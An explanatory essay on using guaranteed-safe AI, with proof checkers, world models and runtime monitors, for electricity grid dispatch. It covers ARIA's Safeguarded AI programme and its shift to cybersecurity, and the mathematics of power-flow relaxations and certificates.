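# Electricity grid balancing as a first application of guaranteed-safe AI

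## How a power grid is kept in balance and what guaranteed-safe AI means

An electricity grid is the network of lines, cables and transformers that connects power stations to consumers. A *system operator* keeps supply and demand equal from moment to moment and keeps the equipment within its physical limits. In Great Britain this is the National Energy System Operator (NESO). *Guaranteed-safe AI* is a proposal from AI safety research to let an AI system act only after a checker has verified a proof that its actions stay within stated limits in a mathematical model of the world. Its supporters named grid balancing as one of its first uses.

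### Frequency, voltage and two kinds of power

The wires of a grid store almost no energy. When someone switches on a kettle, the extra power has to come at once from machines that are already turning. Unless those machines receive more steam, water or fuel, the power comes from their motion and they slow down. The grid's *frequency*, the number of cycles its alternating current completes each second, measures that speed. It is 50 hertz (Hz) in Britain and 60 Hz in North America, and the conventional generators on a network all turn in step with it. Frequency falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand, so it shows the balance of the whole network. According to NESO's *What is frequency?*, the operator must routinely keep it within 0.5 Hz of 50 Hz, and aims to keep it within 0.2 Hz in normal conditions.

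Voltage is a local matter. As NESO's *Reactive power services* explains, frequency is the same across the network, while every point has its own voltage, which depends on the active and reactive power around it. *Active power* does the useful work: it turns motors, heats water and charges batteries. *Reactive power* is energy that flows into and out of electric and magnetic fields in every cycle, with no net delivery. It does no useful work, but it takes up room. If $P$ is the active power and $Q$ the reactive power, the equipment has to carry the combination

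$$S = \sqrt{P^2 + Q^2}$$

so a line that carries 400 megawatts (MW) of active power and 300 megavars (Mvar) of reactive power needs a capacity of 500, in units called megavolt-amperes.

Operators control voltage with reactive power. Injecting it raises the voltage nearby and absorbing it lowers the voltage, but the effect fades quickly with distance. The British operator's *Introduction to Voltage Management* (2021) includes a small example network in which the voltage at one substation is too high overnight. Absorbing 260 Mvar at that substation corrects the voltage. Correcting it from a nearby substation takes 500 Mvar, and from one further away about 812 Mvar, and in both cases the voltage at the substation absorbing the power drops below normal. An operator can therefore have enough reactive capability in total but too little where it is needed.

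### From the first second to the day ahead

*Inertia and the Power Grid* (Denholm, Mai and colleagues, 2020) works through an example in which thirty generators of 1,000 MW each supply a demand of 30,000 MW, and one fails. Demand stays the same, so the other 29 each supply an extra 34 MW from the energy of their spinning mass, which engineers call *inertia*. This happens without any instruction or software. Together the 29 machines hold about 115 gigawatt-seconds of this energy and lose about one gigawatt-second every second. Frequency starts to fall from 60 Hz at roughly 0.26 Hz per second. After about two seconds it reaches 59.5 Hz, the point at which circuit breakers in much of the United States start disconnecting customers to save the rest of the system.

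Automatic response must arrive within that window. Britain's fastest services must start within half a second of a change in frequency and reach full output within one second, according to NESO's *Dynamic Services (DC/DM/DR)*. One of them, Dynamic Containment, must then be able to sustain that output for 15 minutes. Batteries suit this work because they can react many times faster than a steam valve, though like wind and solar farms, they connect through power electronics called inverters and have no natural inertia.

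Human operators act on the scale of minutes. NESO's *An Introduction to Electricity System Operability* (2026) explains that response starts automatically, while a control room operator calls on *reserve* manually. Under a service design from National Grid ESO, NESO's predecessor, Quick Reserve must reach full output within one minute of the instruction and Slow Reserve within fifteen. *Dispatch*, which means deciding how much each running power station produces, happens on a similar scale. ISO-NE (2024), the operator for New England, recalculates it every five minutes. In Britain, generators set their own schedules in the wholesale market. Those schedules become final one hour before delivery, and NESO then pays individual generators and users to depart from them.

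*Unit commitment*, the choice of which stations to switch on, happens hours to days ahead because starting a large station takes time and money and many stations, once started, must run for a minimum period.

"AI for grid balancing" could refer to any of these. In the first second or two, physics and the settings engineers chose beforehand determine the response, so there is nothing to decide. Dispatch and commitment do involve choices, and there is time to calculate before making them. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) includes "real-time power dispatch" among its candidate applications for ARIA, the British research agency that funded the idea.

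### A dispatch problem with two generators

In a simple example, a city will need 380 MW for the next hour. Generator A is far from the city, generates electricity for £20 per megawatt-hour and is already running. It can produce 100 to 400 MW, but the line to the city can carry only 300 MW. Generator B is in the city and generates electricity for £60 per megawatt-hour. It can produce 50 to 200 MW, but it is off, and starting it costs £3,000.

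Write $p_A$ and $p_B$ for the two outputs, and let $u_B$ be 1 if B runs and 0 if it does not. The operator's problem is to minimise

$$20\,p_A + 60\,p_B + 3000\,u_B$$

subject to

$$p_A + p_B = 380, \qquad p_A \le 300, \qquad 100 \le p_A \le 400, \qquad 50\,u_B \le p_B \le 200\,u_B, \qquad u_B \in \{0,1\}.$$

With B off, A would have to send 380 MW down a 300 MW line, so the commitment decision must be to start B. The cheapest dispatch is then 300 MW from A and 80 MW from B, which costs £10,800 to generate, or £13,800 with the start-up. Without the line limit, A could have served the city alone for £7,600, so the limit adds £6,200 in this hour. NESO regards some cost of this kind as inevitable even on an optimised system.

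A short calculation proves that no cheaper split exists. B makes whatever A does not, so the generating cost is $60 \times 380 - 40\,p_A$. Since $p_A$ cannot exceed 300, the cost cannot fall below 22,800 − 12,000 = £10,800. This calculation is a simple example of a *certificate*, an object that proves a property and is much easier to check than to find.

Real problems have the same structure but are much larger. *Markets and Pricing* (Ferris, 2026) formulates dispatch as a least-cost problem in which supply and demand must balance at every point of the network, with simplified power flow equations describing the flow on every line. Most of the difficulty comes from the on-off variables. Each undecided generator doubles the number of cases to compare, so a hundred of them give $2^{100}$ cases for every hour of the schedule.

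### What "guaranteed safe" means

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a guaranteed-safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee. It is a position paper whose co-authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Under its definition, the guarantee must come from three components.

The *world model* describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. Given a state of the world and an action, it returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the system will observe. It returns a set rather than a single distribution because only some uncertainties have known probabilities. For example, an operator may know from long records how often a type of transformer fails, but know only a range for demand in the next five minutes.

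The *safety specification* states precisely which outcomes are acceptable, and with what probability. It assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pairing of a world model with a *policy*, the rule by which the AI system chooses its actions. The number could be, for example, the probability that no line overloads in the next hour. The world model is needed to predict how an output of the AI system, such as "set A to 300 MW", will affect the grid, including whether a line will overload.

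The *verifier* calculates or bounds that number, and the system qualifies if the result falls within a permitted range.

In guaranteed-safe AI, "guaranteed" includes weaker assurances than the word suggests. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0 to level 10 and count levels 8 and above as strong. Level 9 is a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and a proof that the probability is zero (relative to the model) is a special case. Their definition also includes methods whose estimates become correct only in the limit of unlimited computation, a much weaker assurance for a control room. Ordinary testing ranks lower still because it covers only the situations that somebody thought to try.

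Under the definition, the specification should also encode society's criteria for risk, ideally after collective deliberation, and the model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification, erring on the side of caution where feasible. It is very hard to be sure that a model of a grid covers all of these effects.

### One proposal from start to finish

In the city example, B is now running, and an AI system has to set the two generators for the next five minutes. In the world model, demand may take any value from 370 to 390 MW, and the generator assigned to follow demand does so exactly. Under the specification, supply must equal demand, the line must carry no more than 300 MW, and each generator must stay within its range.

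The AI system proposes to hold B at 80 MW and let A follow demand, since A is cheaper. This plan has no valid proof of safety because at a demand of 390 MW, A would send 310 MW down the line. A good verifier returns that case as a counterexample. The system then proposes to hold A at 300 MW and let B follow demand, and attaches a proof. For every demand $d$ between 370 and 390 MW, the line carries 300 MW and B produces $d - 300$, which is between 70 and 90 MW and within B's range of 50 to 200 MW.

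A separate program checks the proof, and the whole approach depends on this separation. A large, opaque AI system can do the hard work of searching for the plan and the proof, while people need to trust only the checker, which Dalrymple and colleagues note can be a few hundred lines of human-written code. The checker's verdict does not depend on what produced the proposal, which in this case could have been a conventional optimiser.

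Once the proof passes, the instructions go out to the generators and a *runtime monitor* starts comparing measurements with the model's assumptions. Suppose demand reaches 395 MW. B can easily produce the 95 MW needed, but the proof covered demand only up to 390 MW, so it no longer applies. The controller can't simply be switched off, because the grid still needs balancing. Dalrymple proposes switching to a backup policy that performs less well but satisfies the specification in a wider range of situations. Here the backup could hold A at 250 MW and let B follow demand, which is provably within limits for any demand from 300 to 450 MW. At a demand of 380 MW, the backup costs £2,000 an hour more than the primary plan.

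In this sequence, the checker examines one five-minute plan at a time. The alternative is to prove once, before deployment, that a trained neural network will never issue an unsafe plan. Dalrymple allows for both. Proving that a single plan is safe is much easier, but the proof has to be finished before the plan is due. If it isn't, the grid runs on the expensive backup.

### A valid proof, an accurate model and a safe grid

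A valid proof shows that the grid is safe only if the model of the grid is accurate. The proof's validity, the model's accuracy and the grid's safety each need their own kind of support.

The checker can confirm that the proof is valid, but not that the model matches the real grid. Suppose B is an ageing gas turbine that needs three minutes to raise its output by 10 MW. The proof above remains valid because B follows demand exactly in the model. On the real grid, supply lags behind demand and frequency falls. In *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, Dalrymple (2025) acknowledges that the guarantee holds only while the system operates in conditions consistent with the model.

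Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the effect of such errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ in each time step, a policy with a valid proof will satisfy its specification in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$ over $n$ steps. A day has 288 five-minute steps and a year has 105,120. If $\epsilon$ is one in ten thousand, the guaranteed probability is about 97% for a day and nearly zero for a year. Keeping it at 99% for a year requires an $\epsilon$ of about one in ten million. The formula is pessimistic, because a wrong model does not always lead to harm and because the monitor and the backup exist to catch errors. Even so, the guarantee for a year of operation depends far more on the accuracy of the model than on the proof.

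Some critics object that the world is too complex to model well enough. The same authors reply that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that a model at least makes them explicit. This is a fair reply, because engineers can dispute a written assumption and a monitor can test it, but the assumption may still be false.

Even with an accurate model, a valid proof covers only what is in the specification. The specification in the example has no voltage limit, so a dispatch plan could meet every condition while the city's voltage leaves its safe range. It also doesn't cover equipment failure. If the line from A trips, B can supply at most 200 MW, so a city that needs 380 MW is 180 MW short even though the dispatch plan passed its check.

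## Why grid balancing was proposed as a first application

Grid balancing was proposed partly because engineers have been modelling electricity grids for decades, and a guarantee that depends so heavily on its model is easiest to give where good models already exist. The other reason was what the British programme was trying to show.

In the founding thesis for ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, Dalrymple set out to rebut three sceptical claims: that nobody can formally specify real-world safety, that an AI system trained to meet such a specification would not be economically competitive, and that even a competitive one would find no users because the economy would adopt mainstream AI instead. Only a working deployment could rebut the last claim. Dalrymple wanted that rebuttal to support a much larger agreement, under which the powers competing over advanced AI would use it only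 inside systems with quantitative guarantees. He thought they might agree if the approach could make superhuman AI safe to use within 15 years and yielded more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI in the meantime.

So ARIA was looking for a showcase. An industry can be a good showcase without being the one that most needs guaranteed-safe AI.

### The argument in seven premises

In August 2024 ARIA invited proposals for applications. The call, from Dalrymple's programme, gave seven criteria for an early demonstration. Applied to grid balancing, they amount to this argument:

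1. Balancing problems range from simple to complex. ARIA wanted each field to supply a "curriculum" of test problems of the same type. The two-generator city could be the first problem and the whole British network the last. A grid meets this condition as long as adding generators and lines makes the problem bigger without changing its nature.
2. The underlying science is settled. The difficulty should come from the number of moving parts or the cost of computing, and engineers should be able to measure what they need. Lines and transformers qualify easily. An operator also has to know how the software inside wind farms, solar farms and batteries will react to a disturbance, which is less certain.
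3. The system is predictable. Small differences in starting conditions must not swamp the forecast, as they do in weather a few weeks ahead. Five-minute dispatch has little trouble here. Day-ahead commitment depends partly on wind and cloud, so its world model has to allow a range of outcomes, and a wider range means paying for more reserve.
4. Unreliability is what keeps AI out of the control room. If operators have other reasons for refusing it, a proof won't change their minds. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), Thomas Morstyn, who leads a project on household devices called SAGEflex, describes the lack of rigorous safeguards as "the fundamental gap for industry adoption". He is a specialist in the field, but also a researcher whom ARIA pays to close that gap. An operator might put cost or legal liability first.
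5. Bias in the data does not spoil the result. Developers need data free of systematic bias, or a plan for dealing with it. Measurements of voltage and power raise few problems of this kind, but a system trained on past control-room decisions would learn the operators' habits too.
6. Success would be worth billions of pounds. What counts is the gain from better decisions, which is smaller than the total an operator spends on balancing.
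7. A baseline exists. Operators already solve the problem by approximate or expensive methods, so researchers can compare a new system with current practice, provided that the operator shares its data.

If all seven hold, grid balancing is a good place for an early demonstration, though it would not be the only one. ARIA listed about twenty fields, from railway signals to vaccine production, although energy came first in both the call and the official procurement notice.

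The list included five grid tasks. Two involve acting on the grid as it runs: dispatching power in real time, and monitoring and stabilising the grid's *phase*, the relative timing of the alternating current at different points. The others were forecasting demand with probabilities attached, keeping network models up to date as households install solar panels, and planning new transmission capacity. The premises fit dispatch best. Predictability is harder to assume for transmission planning, which depends on demand decades away. Phase is also a weaker fit, because it can go wrong within seconds and depends on the inverter software that operators know least about. Dispatch is also the task that existing software does best, which matters for the main objection to the proposal.

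### Dalrymple's case for smaller margins

Dalrymple took the argument to a wider audience in June 2025, a few weeks after the blackout in Spain and Portugal. Much of his article is about safety margins. Operators keep power stations running at part load as a reserve, and they often keep coal and gas plants on when renewable energy is abundant because those plants are more predictable. He says operators are this cautious because they don't know in detail how close they are to a blackout. The result is wasted renewable energy and a British balancing bill of more than £3 billion a year.

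An AI system that forecast weather and demand in finer detail, and charged and discharged batteries accordingly, could operate with less reserve capacity. Dalrymple argued that nobody should trust such a system based on tests alone. Engineers might test it against equipment failures in many kinds of weather and still miss the case where a transformer overheats in an unexpected heatwave just as cloud cuts solar output. Fixing the faults they find can also create new ones. For example, a rule against shutting down a power station when demand is high could block a necessary emergency shutdown. A proof would cover every condition in the model. He compared this approach with structural engineering and with nuclear power, where standards often require a chance of dangerous failure below 1 in 10,000 per year.

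The figure in the nuclear comparison is a very strict standard. Under Dalrymple and colleagues' formula for model error, a controller acting every five minutes could guarantee it only if its model were wrong in fewer than about one step in a billion.

His case is also stronger on cost than on blackouts. One of his examples is the substation fire that closed Heathrow Airport for a day in 2025 and led to more than 1,300 flight cancellations. He suggests that a specialised AI system could watch for the precursors of transformer failure, such as degraded oil and worn insulation. That might work, but it is fault prediction, and a proof about dispatch would not have stopped the fire. There is also a tension between the two benefits, because smaller margins save money by keeping less plant on standby, and that plant helps when something happens that is not in the model. A guarantee is a good reason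 to trim the reserve held against risks in the model but not the reserve that covers everything else, and the same megawatts usually serve both purposes.

### What ordinary optimisation already does

Grid operators were using mathematical optimisation long before anyone proposed guaranteed-safe AI. *Assured autonomy* (2025), a paper on combining generative AI with operations research, treats the power grid as the clearest example of a sector that already works this way. Operators plan for bad conditions rather than average ones, and they follow fixed rules: supply must equal demand, flows must stay within thermal and voltage limits, and the system must remain stable after any credible failure. Conventional solvers find the dispatch and can often prove how close it is to the cheapest possible, as in the two-generator example. This raises the question of what is left for AI to do.

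Some engineers who favour using AI on the grid would not let it do the calculations. The central design rule of *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) is that nobody should treat a language model as a source of numerical truth. An AI agent can call a power-flow solver or a dispatch optimiser, and separate checks then test the answer for voltage violations, energy shortfalls and power imbalances. *Assured autonomy* gives language models a similar role. They improve the interface and the explanations, while explicit optimisation keeps the grid within its limits.

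The best reply is that, even if AI isn't needed for routine dispatch, it could help with the work around it. People still have to build the models that solvers use and keep them current, and AI could do much of that work. Dispatch software commonly uses simplified power flow equations, so somebody has to check its plans against the fuller physics. The University of Oxford also expects millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries to be too complex for central control. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* notes that engineers already check line flows, voltages and input assumptions before they use a solver's result. Those checks usually cover particular cases that someone has calculated, whereas a certificate can cover every level of demand in a range. An AI system might find such certificates for problems that are too hard to work through by hand.

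This reply shows that there is room for improvement, but not that AI would deliver it, especially since conventional methods can also produce plans that hold over a range of demand. A comparison would be more informative than further argument. The founding thesis called for one in which a learned controller for a complex system, with verified bounds on its safety, would beat uncertified alternatives on both performance and resilience, at least in simulation. ARIA cancelled the strand of work that was meant to produce this comparison.

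### From grids to cybersecurity

ARIA planned the applications work in two phases. In the first, £5.4 million would pay about ten teams to spend 12 to 15 months finding out what users needed, gathering data and simulators, and writing test problems by hand. In the second, two to four teams would build products with tools from the rest of the programme. The funding call lists the second-phase budget as £8.4 million in one place and £8.2 million in another. The stretch goal was for an operator to have a safeguarded system in practical use by 2028. ARIA funded nine first-phase teams.

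Dawei Qiu and Zhong Fan at the University of Exeter led SAINTES, one of the grid projects. The university advertised for two postdoctoral researchers to work on it for 15 months from 27 January 2025. They would develop "safe and scalable AI decision support tools for energy systems" and open-source software for simulation and decision-making. Decision support is a more modest aim than autonomous control because a person in the control room still chooses what to do. ARIA has announced no results from SAINTES on its programme page, which features a project on pharmaceutical supply chains. Qiu also leads a separate collaboration with Bath, Bristol and Cardiff, described in GW4's *AI-Driven Digital Transformation for Sustainable Energy Network*, so an Exeter paper on AI and grids may not come from SAINTES.

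ARIA dropped the machine-learning strand first. ARIA (2025) had offered a single £18 million grant for it, with a deadline of 1 October 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, Dalrymple said he was probably going to select nobody. Frontier models were improving so quickly that he expected many of the capabilities the grant would have funded to arrive anyway. When a colleague asked why they didn't just stop the selection, he quickly agreed to do so.

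ARIA dropped the second phase of applications, which the interview does not mention, in a later and separate decision. It announced this between 1 January and 25 March 2026, around the time it had meant to choose the second-phase teams. The announcement has no date, but it places the machine-learning decision "late last year", which puts it in 2026, and Longterm Wiki (2026), a reference site that checks grant records, found it on ARIA's programme page on 25 March. The existing projects could run to their scheduled end, and ARIA was considering extensions for a few of them.

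In May 2026 the new programme director, Nora Ammann, published a revised thesis that moves the £18 million into open-source tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and makes cybersecurity the first application. ARIA then opened a £20 million call for cybersecurity projects and now funds eight of them with £22 million. This reversed the approach of the 2024 call, which had left out verified software because the AI community already considered it possible and valuable, and ARIA wanted to change people's minds about something harder.

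The new thesis still gives grid balancing as an example of what the tools might eventually do. Ammann leaves open whether to hold another applications call in 2027, the programme's last year. For now, ARIA's funding page lists cybersecurity as the only area open for proposals.

The stated value of such applications also changed, from billions of pounds to hundreds of millions of pounds a year. Both figures can be right, because the founding thesis gave a net present value, which adds up the benefits of many years and discounts the later ones. For example, a benefit of £300 million a year for 20 years, discounted at 3.5%, has a present value of about £4.3 billion. Neither figure helps much in judging the grid, since the same range also covers supply chains and clinical trials, and the revised thesis contains no separate calculation for balancing.

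### Whether ARIA's reasons count against grids

Most of ARIA's reasons do not weaken the case for a grid application. Faster progress in AI made a dedicated machine-learning team less necessary, and if anything it makes a grid application easier, because better models can find more proofs. The other main reason concerned ARIA's hope of demonstrating a much safer way to release powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot. That plan assumed developers might not make high-risk models openly available, but they did. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on the safer method has become less likely. A grid demonstration would now do less to change how the world deploys AI, but it would be just as useful to a grid operator.

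Two of the arguments for cybersecurity also suggest disadvantages of starting with grids. Dalrymple said in the November interview that he wanted results sooner, and that feedback comes much faster in information technology. ARIA's more fundamental argument, in its cybersecurity call, is that the ways to attack a system purely through its code are bounded and, in principle, possible to describe completely. Nobody can say that of a grid, where the model has to account for weather, ageing equipment and the behaviour of millions of customers. ARIA admits that software specifications can be incomplete too, and plans to pay a team of attackers to look for the gaps. A grid operator can't let attackers black out a city to test its model, so errors in the model are harder to find before they cause harm.

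Ammann also writes in her thesis that it may not be feasible to find an explicit formula proving that a neural network controlling a power grid keeps it stable. She proposes instead training a second network to serve as the certificate of stability, which a small trusted program would then check. Her doubt is about proofs covering a whole controller and doesn't extend to the easier job of checking one dispatch plan at a time.

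Grids may still benefit from the new direction. In the November interview, Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall. He named power grids among the systems that used to connect over dedicated wires and now connect over the internet.

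## Power flow equations and what can be proved from them

In the two-generator example, all of A's power went down one line, so the proof needed only addition. Real networks have loops, so power can take several routes. Operators set what the generators produce and what voltages they hold, and physics determines the rest, including how the power divides among the routes. To prove anything about a dispatch plan, a verifier needs equations that turn those settings into a flow on every line and a voltage at every *bus* (a point where lines, generators and customers connect).

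### The AC equations

The voltage at a bus is a wave. Its size at bus $i$ is $V_i$, usually given *per unit*, as a fraction of the nominal value, so 1.05 means 5% above nominal. Its timing is an angle $\theta_i$, and $\theta_{ij} = \theta_i - \theta_j$ is the amount by which the wave at bus $i$ leads the wave at bus $j$. The line between them has a resistance $r$, which turns some of the power into heat, and a reactance $x$, an opposition to alternating current that comes from the line's magnetic field. Let $g = r/(r^2+x^2)$ and $b = x/(r^2+x^2)$. Leaving out the line's own capacitance, the active and reactive power entering it at bus $i$ are

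$$P_{ij} = g V_i^2 - g V_i V_j \cos\theta_{ij} + b V_i V_j \sin\theta_{ij}$$

$$Q_{ij} = b V_i^2 - b V_i V_j \cos\theta_{ij} - g V_i V_j \sin\theta_{ij}$$

(Many textbooks define $b$ with the opposite sign.)

On a high-voltage line $b$ is much larger than $g$, so the sine term dominates the first equation and active power flows from the bus with the leading wave to the bus with the lagging wave. The two $b$ terms in the second equation add up to $b V_i (V_i - V_j\cos\theta_{ij})$, which is why reactive power tends to flow from higher voltage to lower. The $g$ terms mostly account for losses. The active power entering at the two ends adds up to $g(V_i^2 + V_j^2 - 2V_iV_j\cos\theta_{ij})$, which is the heat the line gives off and is never negative.

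At every bus, generation minus demand must equal the total flowing out into the lines:

$$P_i^{\text{gen}} - P_i^{\text{dem}} = \sum_j P_{ij}, \qquad Q_i^{\text{gen}} - Q_i^{\text{dem}} = \sum_j Q_{ij}.$$

A dispatch plan is acceptable if the solution also keeps every generator and voltage within its range and $\sqrt{P_{ij}^2 + Q_{ij}^2}$ below each line's capacity. *Optimal power flow* is the problem of finding the cheapest acceptable plan.

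These equations describe the state the grid settles into, but not how it gets there. They also assume that the three phases of each circuit carry equal loads, which is reasonable for transmission but often wrong on a residential street.

### The linear approximation

The simplified equations in dispatch software are usually a linear version of these, called *DC power flow*. (The grid still runs on alternating current. The name comes from the resemblance to a direct-current circuit.) It assumes that lines have no resistance, that every voltage is exactly 1 per unit, and that angles are small enough for $\sin\theta$ to equal $\theta$ in radians. Then $g = 0$, $b = 1/x$ and

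$$P_{ij} = \frac{\theta_i - \theta_j}{x}.$$

Reactive power drops out altogether.

If a line has $x = 0.1$ and an angle of 30 degrees across it, and one unit of power is 100 MW, the AC equation without losses gives 500 MW and the DC equation gives 524 MW. The DC figure is 4.7% too high because it uses $\theta$, which is 0.524, in place of $\sin\theta$, which is 0.500. At 10 degrees the error is only 0.5%. The assumption about voltage can cause a larger error. If both ends of the line are at 0.95 per unit, the true flow at 30 degrees is 451 MW, and the DC figure is 16% too high.

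For a safety proof, the DC model's omission of reactive power is the bigger problem. With nominal voltages and a 30-degree angle difference between its ends, the line also takes in 134 Mvar at each end, so it carries $\sqrt{500^2 + 134^2}$, or 518 MVA. A DC dispatch that puts 500 MW on this line satisfies a 510 MVA limit, and the proof is valid in the DC model, but the real line is overloaded. The DC model also can't support any claim about voltage, because it assumes that all voltages are nominal.

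### Three buses and a detour

The DC model is good at predicting how power splits between routes. Suppose three identical lines connect three buses in a triangle. A generator at bus 1 sends 300 MW to customers at bus 3, and bus 2 neither produces nor consumes power. All the power that reaches bus 2 must leave it, so the flows from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 are equal, and the angle at bus 2 is halfway between the other two. The angle difference across each line of the detour is therefore half that across the direct line, and so is the flow. The direct line carries 200 MW and the detour carries 100 MW.

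The full AC equations give almost the same result. With nominal voltages, no losses and a voltage angle difference of 30 degrees across the direct line, the split is 198 MW and 102 MW.

If the direct line can carry only 180 MW, the operator would have to shift some production to a second generator at bus 2, because it can't choose to send the extra 20 MW along the longer path. Two thirds of bus 1's output flows over the direct line, compared with one third of bus 2's, so each megawatt shifted from bus 1 to bus 2 reduces the line's flow by only a third of a megawatt. Clearing the 20 MW overload means shifting 60 MW, probably to a more expensive generator.

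Fixed shares also make proofs easy. Suppose demand at bus 3 can range from 280 to 320 MW, with bus 1 held at 220 MW and bus 2 supplying the rest. The flow on the direct line rises steadily with demand, so the verifier only has to check 320 MW, where the line carries exactly 180 MW. In a linear model with thousands of uncertain demands, the worst case for each line still occurs with every demand at one end of its range, and a computer can find it almost instantly.

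### Why the AC problem is hard

A set is *convex* if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Minimising a convex cost over a convex set is comparatively easy, because a solution that no small change can improve is the best in the whole set. The states that satisfy the AC equations don't form a convex set. On the line above, an angle of zero gives no flow and an angle of 60 degrees gives 866 MW. The point halfway between these two states is 30 degrees and 433 MW, which is impossible because the equation gives 500 MW at 30 degrees.

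*Theoretical Perspectives on Jabr-Type Convex Relaxations for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Riccardi, Bernardelli and Gualandi, 2026) reports that finding the cheapest dispatch and deciding whether an acceptable one exists are both strongly NP-hard. No known method is fast on every network. *Real-Time Neural Distributed Energy Resources Dispatch with Feasibility Guarantees* (2026) reports that the set of acceptable dispatches can also have holes, which rules out some geometric methods for moving a nearly acceptable dispatch back into the set. Ordinary solvers often find good dispatches anyway, but finding one doesn't prove that no cheaper dispatch exists.

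### Relaxations and what they certify

A *relaxation* is an easier problem whose solutions include all those of the original. The *second-order cone* relaxation, which Rabih Jabr introduced for power flow, starts by giving names to the awkward products:

$$c_{ii} = V_i^2, \qquad c_{ij} = V_iV_j\cos\theta_{ij}, \qquad s_{ij} = V_iV_j\sin\theta_{ij}.$$

The flows are linear in these variables, for example $P_{ij} = g\,c_{ii} - g\,c_{ij} + b\,s_{ij}$. The difficult conditions are now that $c_{ij}^2 + s_{ij}^2 = c_{ii}c_{jj}$ on every line and that angle differences add up to zero around every loop. The relaxation weakens the equality to $c_{ij}^2 + s_{ij}^2 \le c_{ii}c_{jj}$, which describes a convex cone, and drops the loop condition.

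On the three-bus network, dropping that condition makes the relaxation seriously overstate how much power can be delivered. If the direct line can carry 150 MW, bus 1 can deliver only 225 MW to bus 3 in the DC model, because two thirds of the power takes the direct line. The relaxation doesn't link the flows on the two routes, so it allows 150 MW on each and delivers the full 300 MW, even though no set of angles could produce those flows. Networks without loops avoid this problem, and there the relaxed optimum is sometimes physically possible, but Riccardi and colleagues note that many of the proofs assume customers will accept more power than they asked for.

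The *semidefinite* relaxation is tighter but slower. It treats each bus voltage as a complex number and collects the products $W_{ij} = V_iV_j^*$ in one matrix. A $W$ built from actual voltages has no negative eigenvalues and has rank one, meaning that a single list of voltages generates every entry. The relaxation keeps the eigenvalue condition and drops the rank condition. If the solution still has rank one, it corresponds to actual voltages. *Probabilistic N-k Failure-Identification for Power Systems* (2017) writes the second-order cone condition as $|W_{ij}|^2 \le W_{ii}W_{jj}$ for each transmission line separately, whereas the semidefinite condition applies to the whole matrix. *Recent Advances in Computational Methods for the Power Flow Equations* (2015) reviews a hierarchy of even tighter relaxations, including some that mix semidefinite and cone conditions.

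The *quadratic convex* relaxation keeps voltages and angles as variables and encloses each sine, cosine and product between convex bounds. The bounds are tighter when the variables are known to lie in narrower ranges. If two voltages lie between 0.9 and 1.1, the standard bounds on their product when both equal 1 are 0.99 and 1.01. If they lie between 0.95 and 1.05, the bounds are 0.9975 and 1.0025. Halving the ranges cuts the gap between the bounds to a quarter, so it is worth using computing time to narrow the ranges first.

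*Strengthening AC optimal power flow relaxation through offline bound tightening* (An, Crozier and Dey, 2026) does this in advance for a range of demands. The method minimises and maximises each voltage product over a relaxed model in which every demand may vary, then reuses these bounds in a linear relaxation. With demand varying by up to 10%, on standard test networks of fewer than 1,000 buses, the average gap between the relaxed cost and the cost of a real AC solution was 4.32%. Repeating the calculation for each new demand reduced the gap only to 3.80% and took about 272 times as long. The gap varied widely between networks and was nearly 20% on one 30-bus network. The advance calculation took almost nine hours for a 500-bus network, and its results apply only while the same lines are in service.

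No physical plan can cost less than the relaxed minimum, so a gap of 4% means that the current plan costs at most about 4% more than the cheapest possible one. If the relaxed problem has no solution, the original has none either, which proves that the available generators cannot meet that demand within the limits. But a relaxed solution does not prove that a physical one exists, and its settings may be impossible, like the 150 MW on each route above. An operator therefore has to check a relaxed solution against the full equations before dispatching from it.

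### From a bound on cost to a proof of safety

The same relaxation can prove safety if the verifier maximises a violation instead of minimising a cost. Suppose a line has a limit of 300 MW, demand may vary within a stated range, and the generators follow a stated rule. The verifier computes the largest flow on that line over the relaxed set. If the result is 290 MW, no physical state in the range can overload the line, because the relaxed set contains every physical state. If the result is 310 MW, the test is inconclusive, because the relaxed set also contains impossible states and the flow may come from one of them. The verifier can then split the demand range in two and bound the flow in each half separately, where the relaxation is tighter.

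This method shows that every solution of the equations is within limits, but not that a solution exists. With nominal voltages, the line in the earlier example can carry at most 1,000 MW, whatever the angle, because a sine never exceeds 1. If a plan needs 1,100 MW from it, the equations have no solution, so the claim "every solution is safe" is true but gives no assurance that the plan will work.

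A *convex restriction* fills this gap. It is a convex region that lies entirely inside the acceptable set, where a relaxation lies outside it. On the same line, the equation $\sin\theta = Px$ is equivalent to

$$\theta = Px + (\theta - \sin\theta).$$

For angles between 0 and 0.6 radians, the bracket lies between 0 and 0.035. For any transfer up to 500 MW, $Px$ lies between 0 and 0.5, so the right-hand side lies between 0 and 0.535, which is inside the original interval. A continuous function that maps an interval into itself must map some point to itself. This proves, without solving the equation for any particular transfer, that a solution with an angle below 0.6 radians exists for every transfer from 0 to 500 MW.

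*Convex Restriction of Power Flow Feasibility Sets* (2018) extends this argument to whole networks, replacing the interval with a box of angles and voltages, and derives explicit quadratic conditions. *Feasible Path Identification in Optimal Power Flow with Sequential Convex Restriction* (2019) adds line limits. It proves that if the conditions hold for given generator settings, a state satisfying all the AC constraints exists. The only heavy computation is one matrix inversion at a known operating point. Because the region is convex, every setting on the straight line between two certified settings is also certified, which is useful when moving from one dispatch to the next. The method is conservative, since safe plans outside the certified region get no certificate, but in the 2018 tests the region came very close to the true limit along some boundaries.

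### Neural networks that predict dispatch

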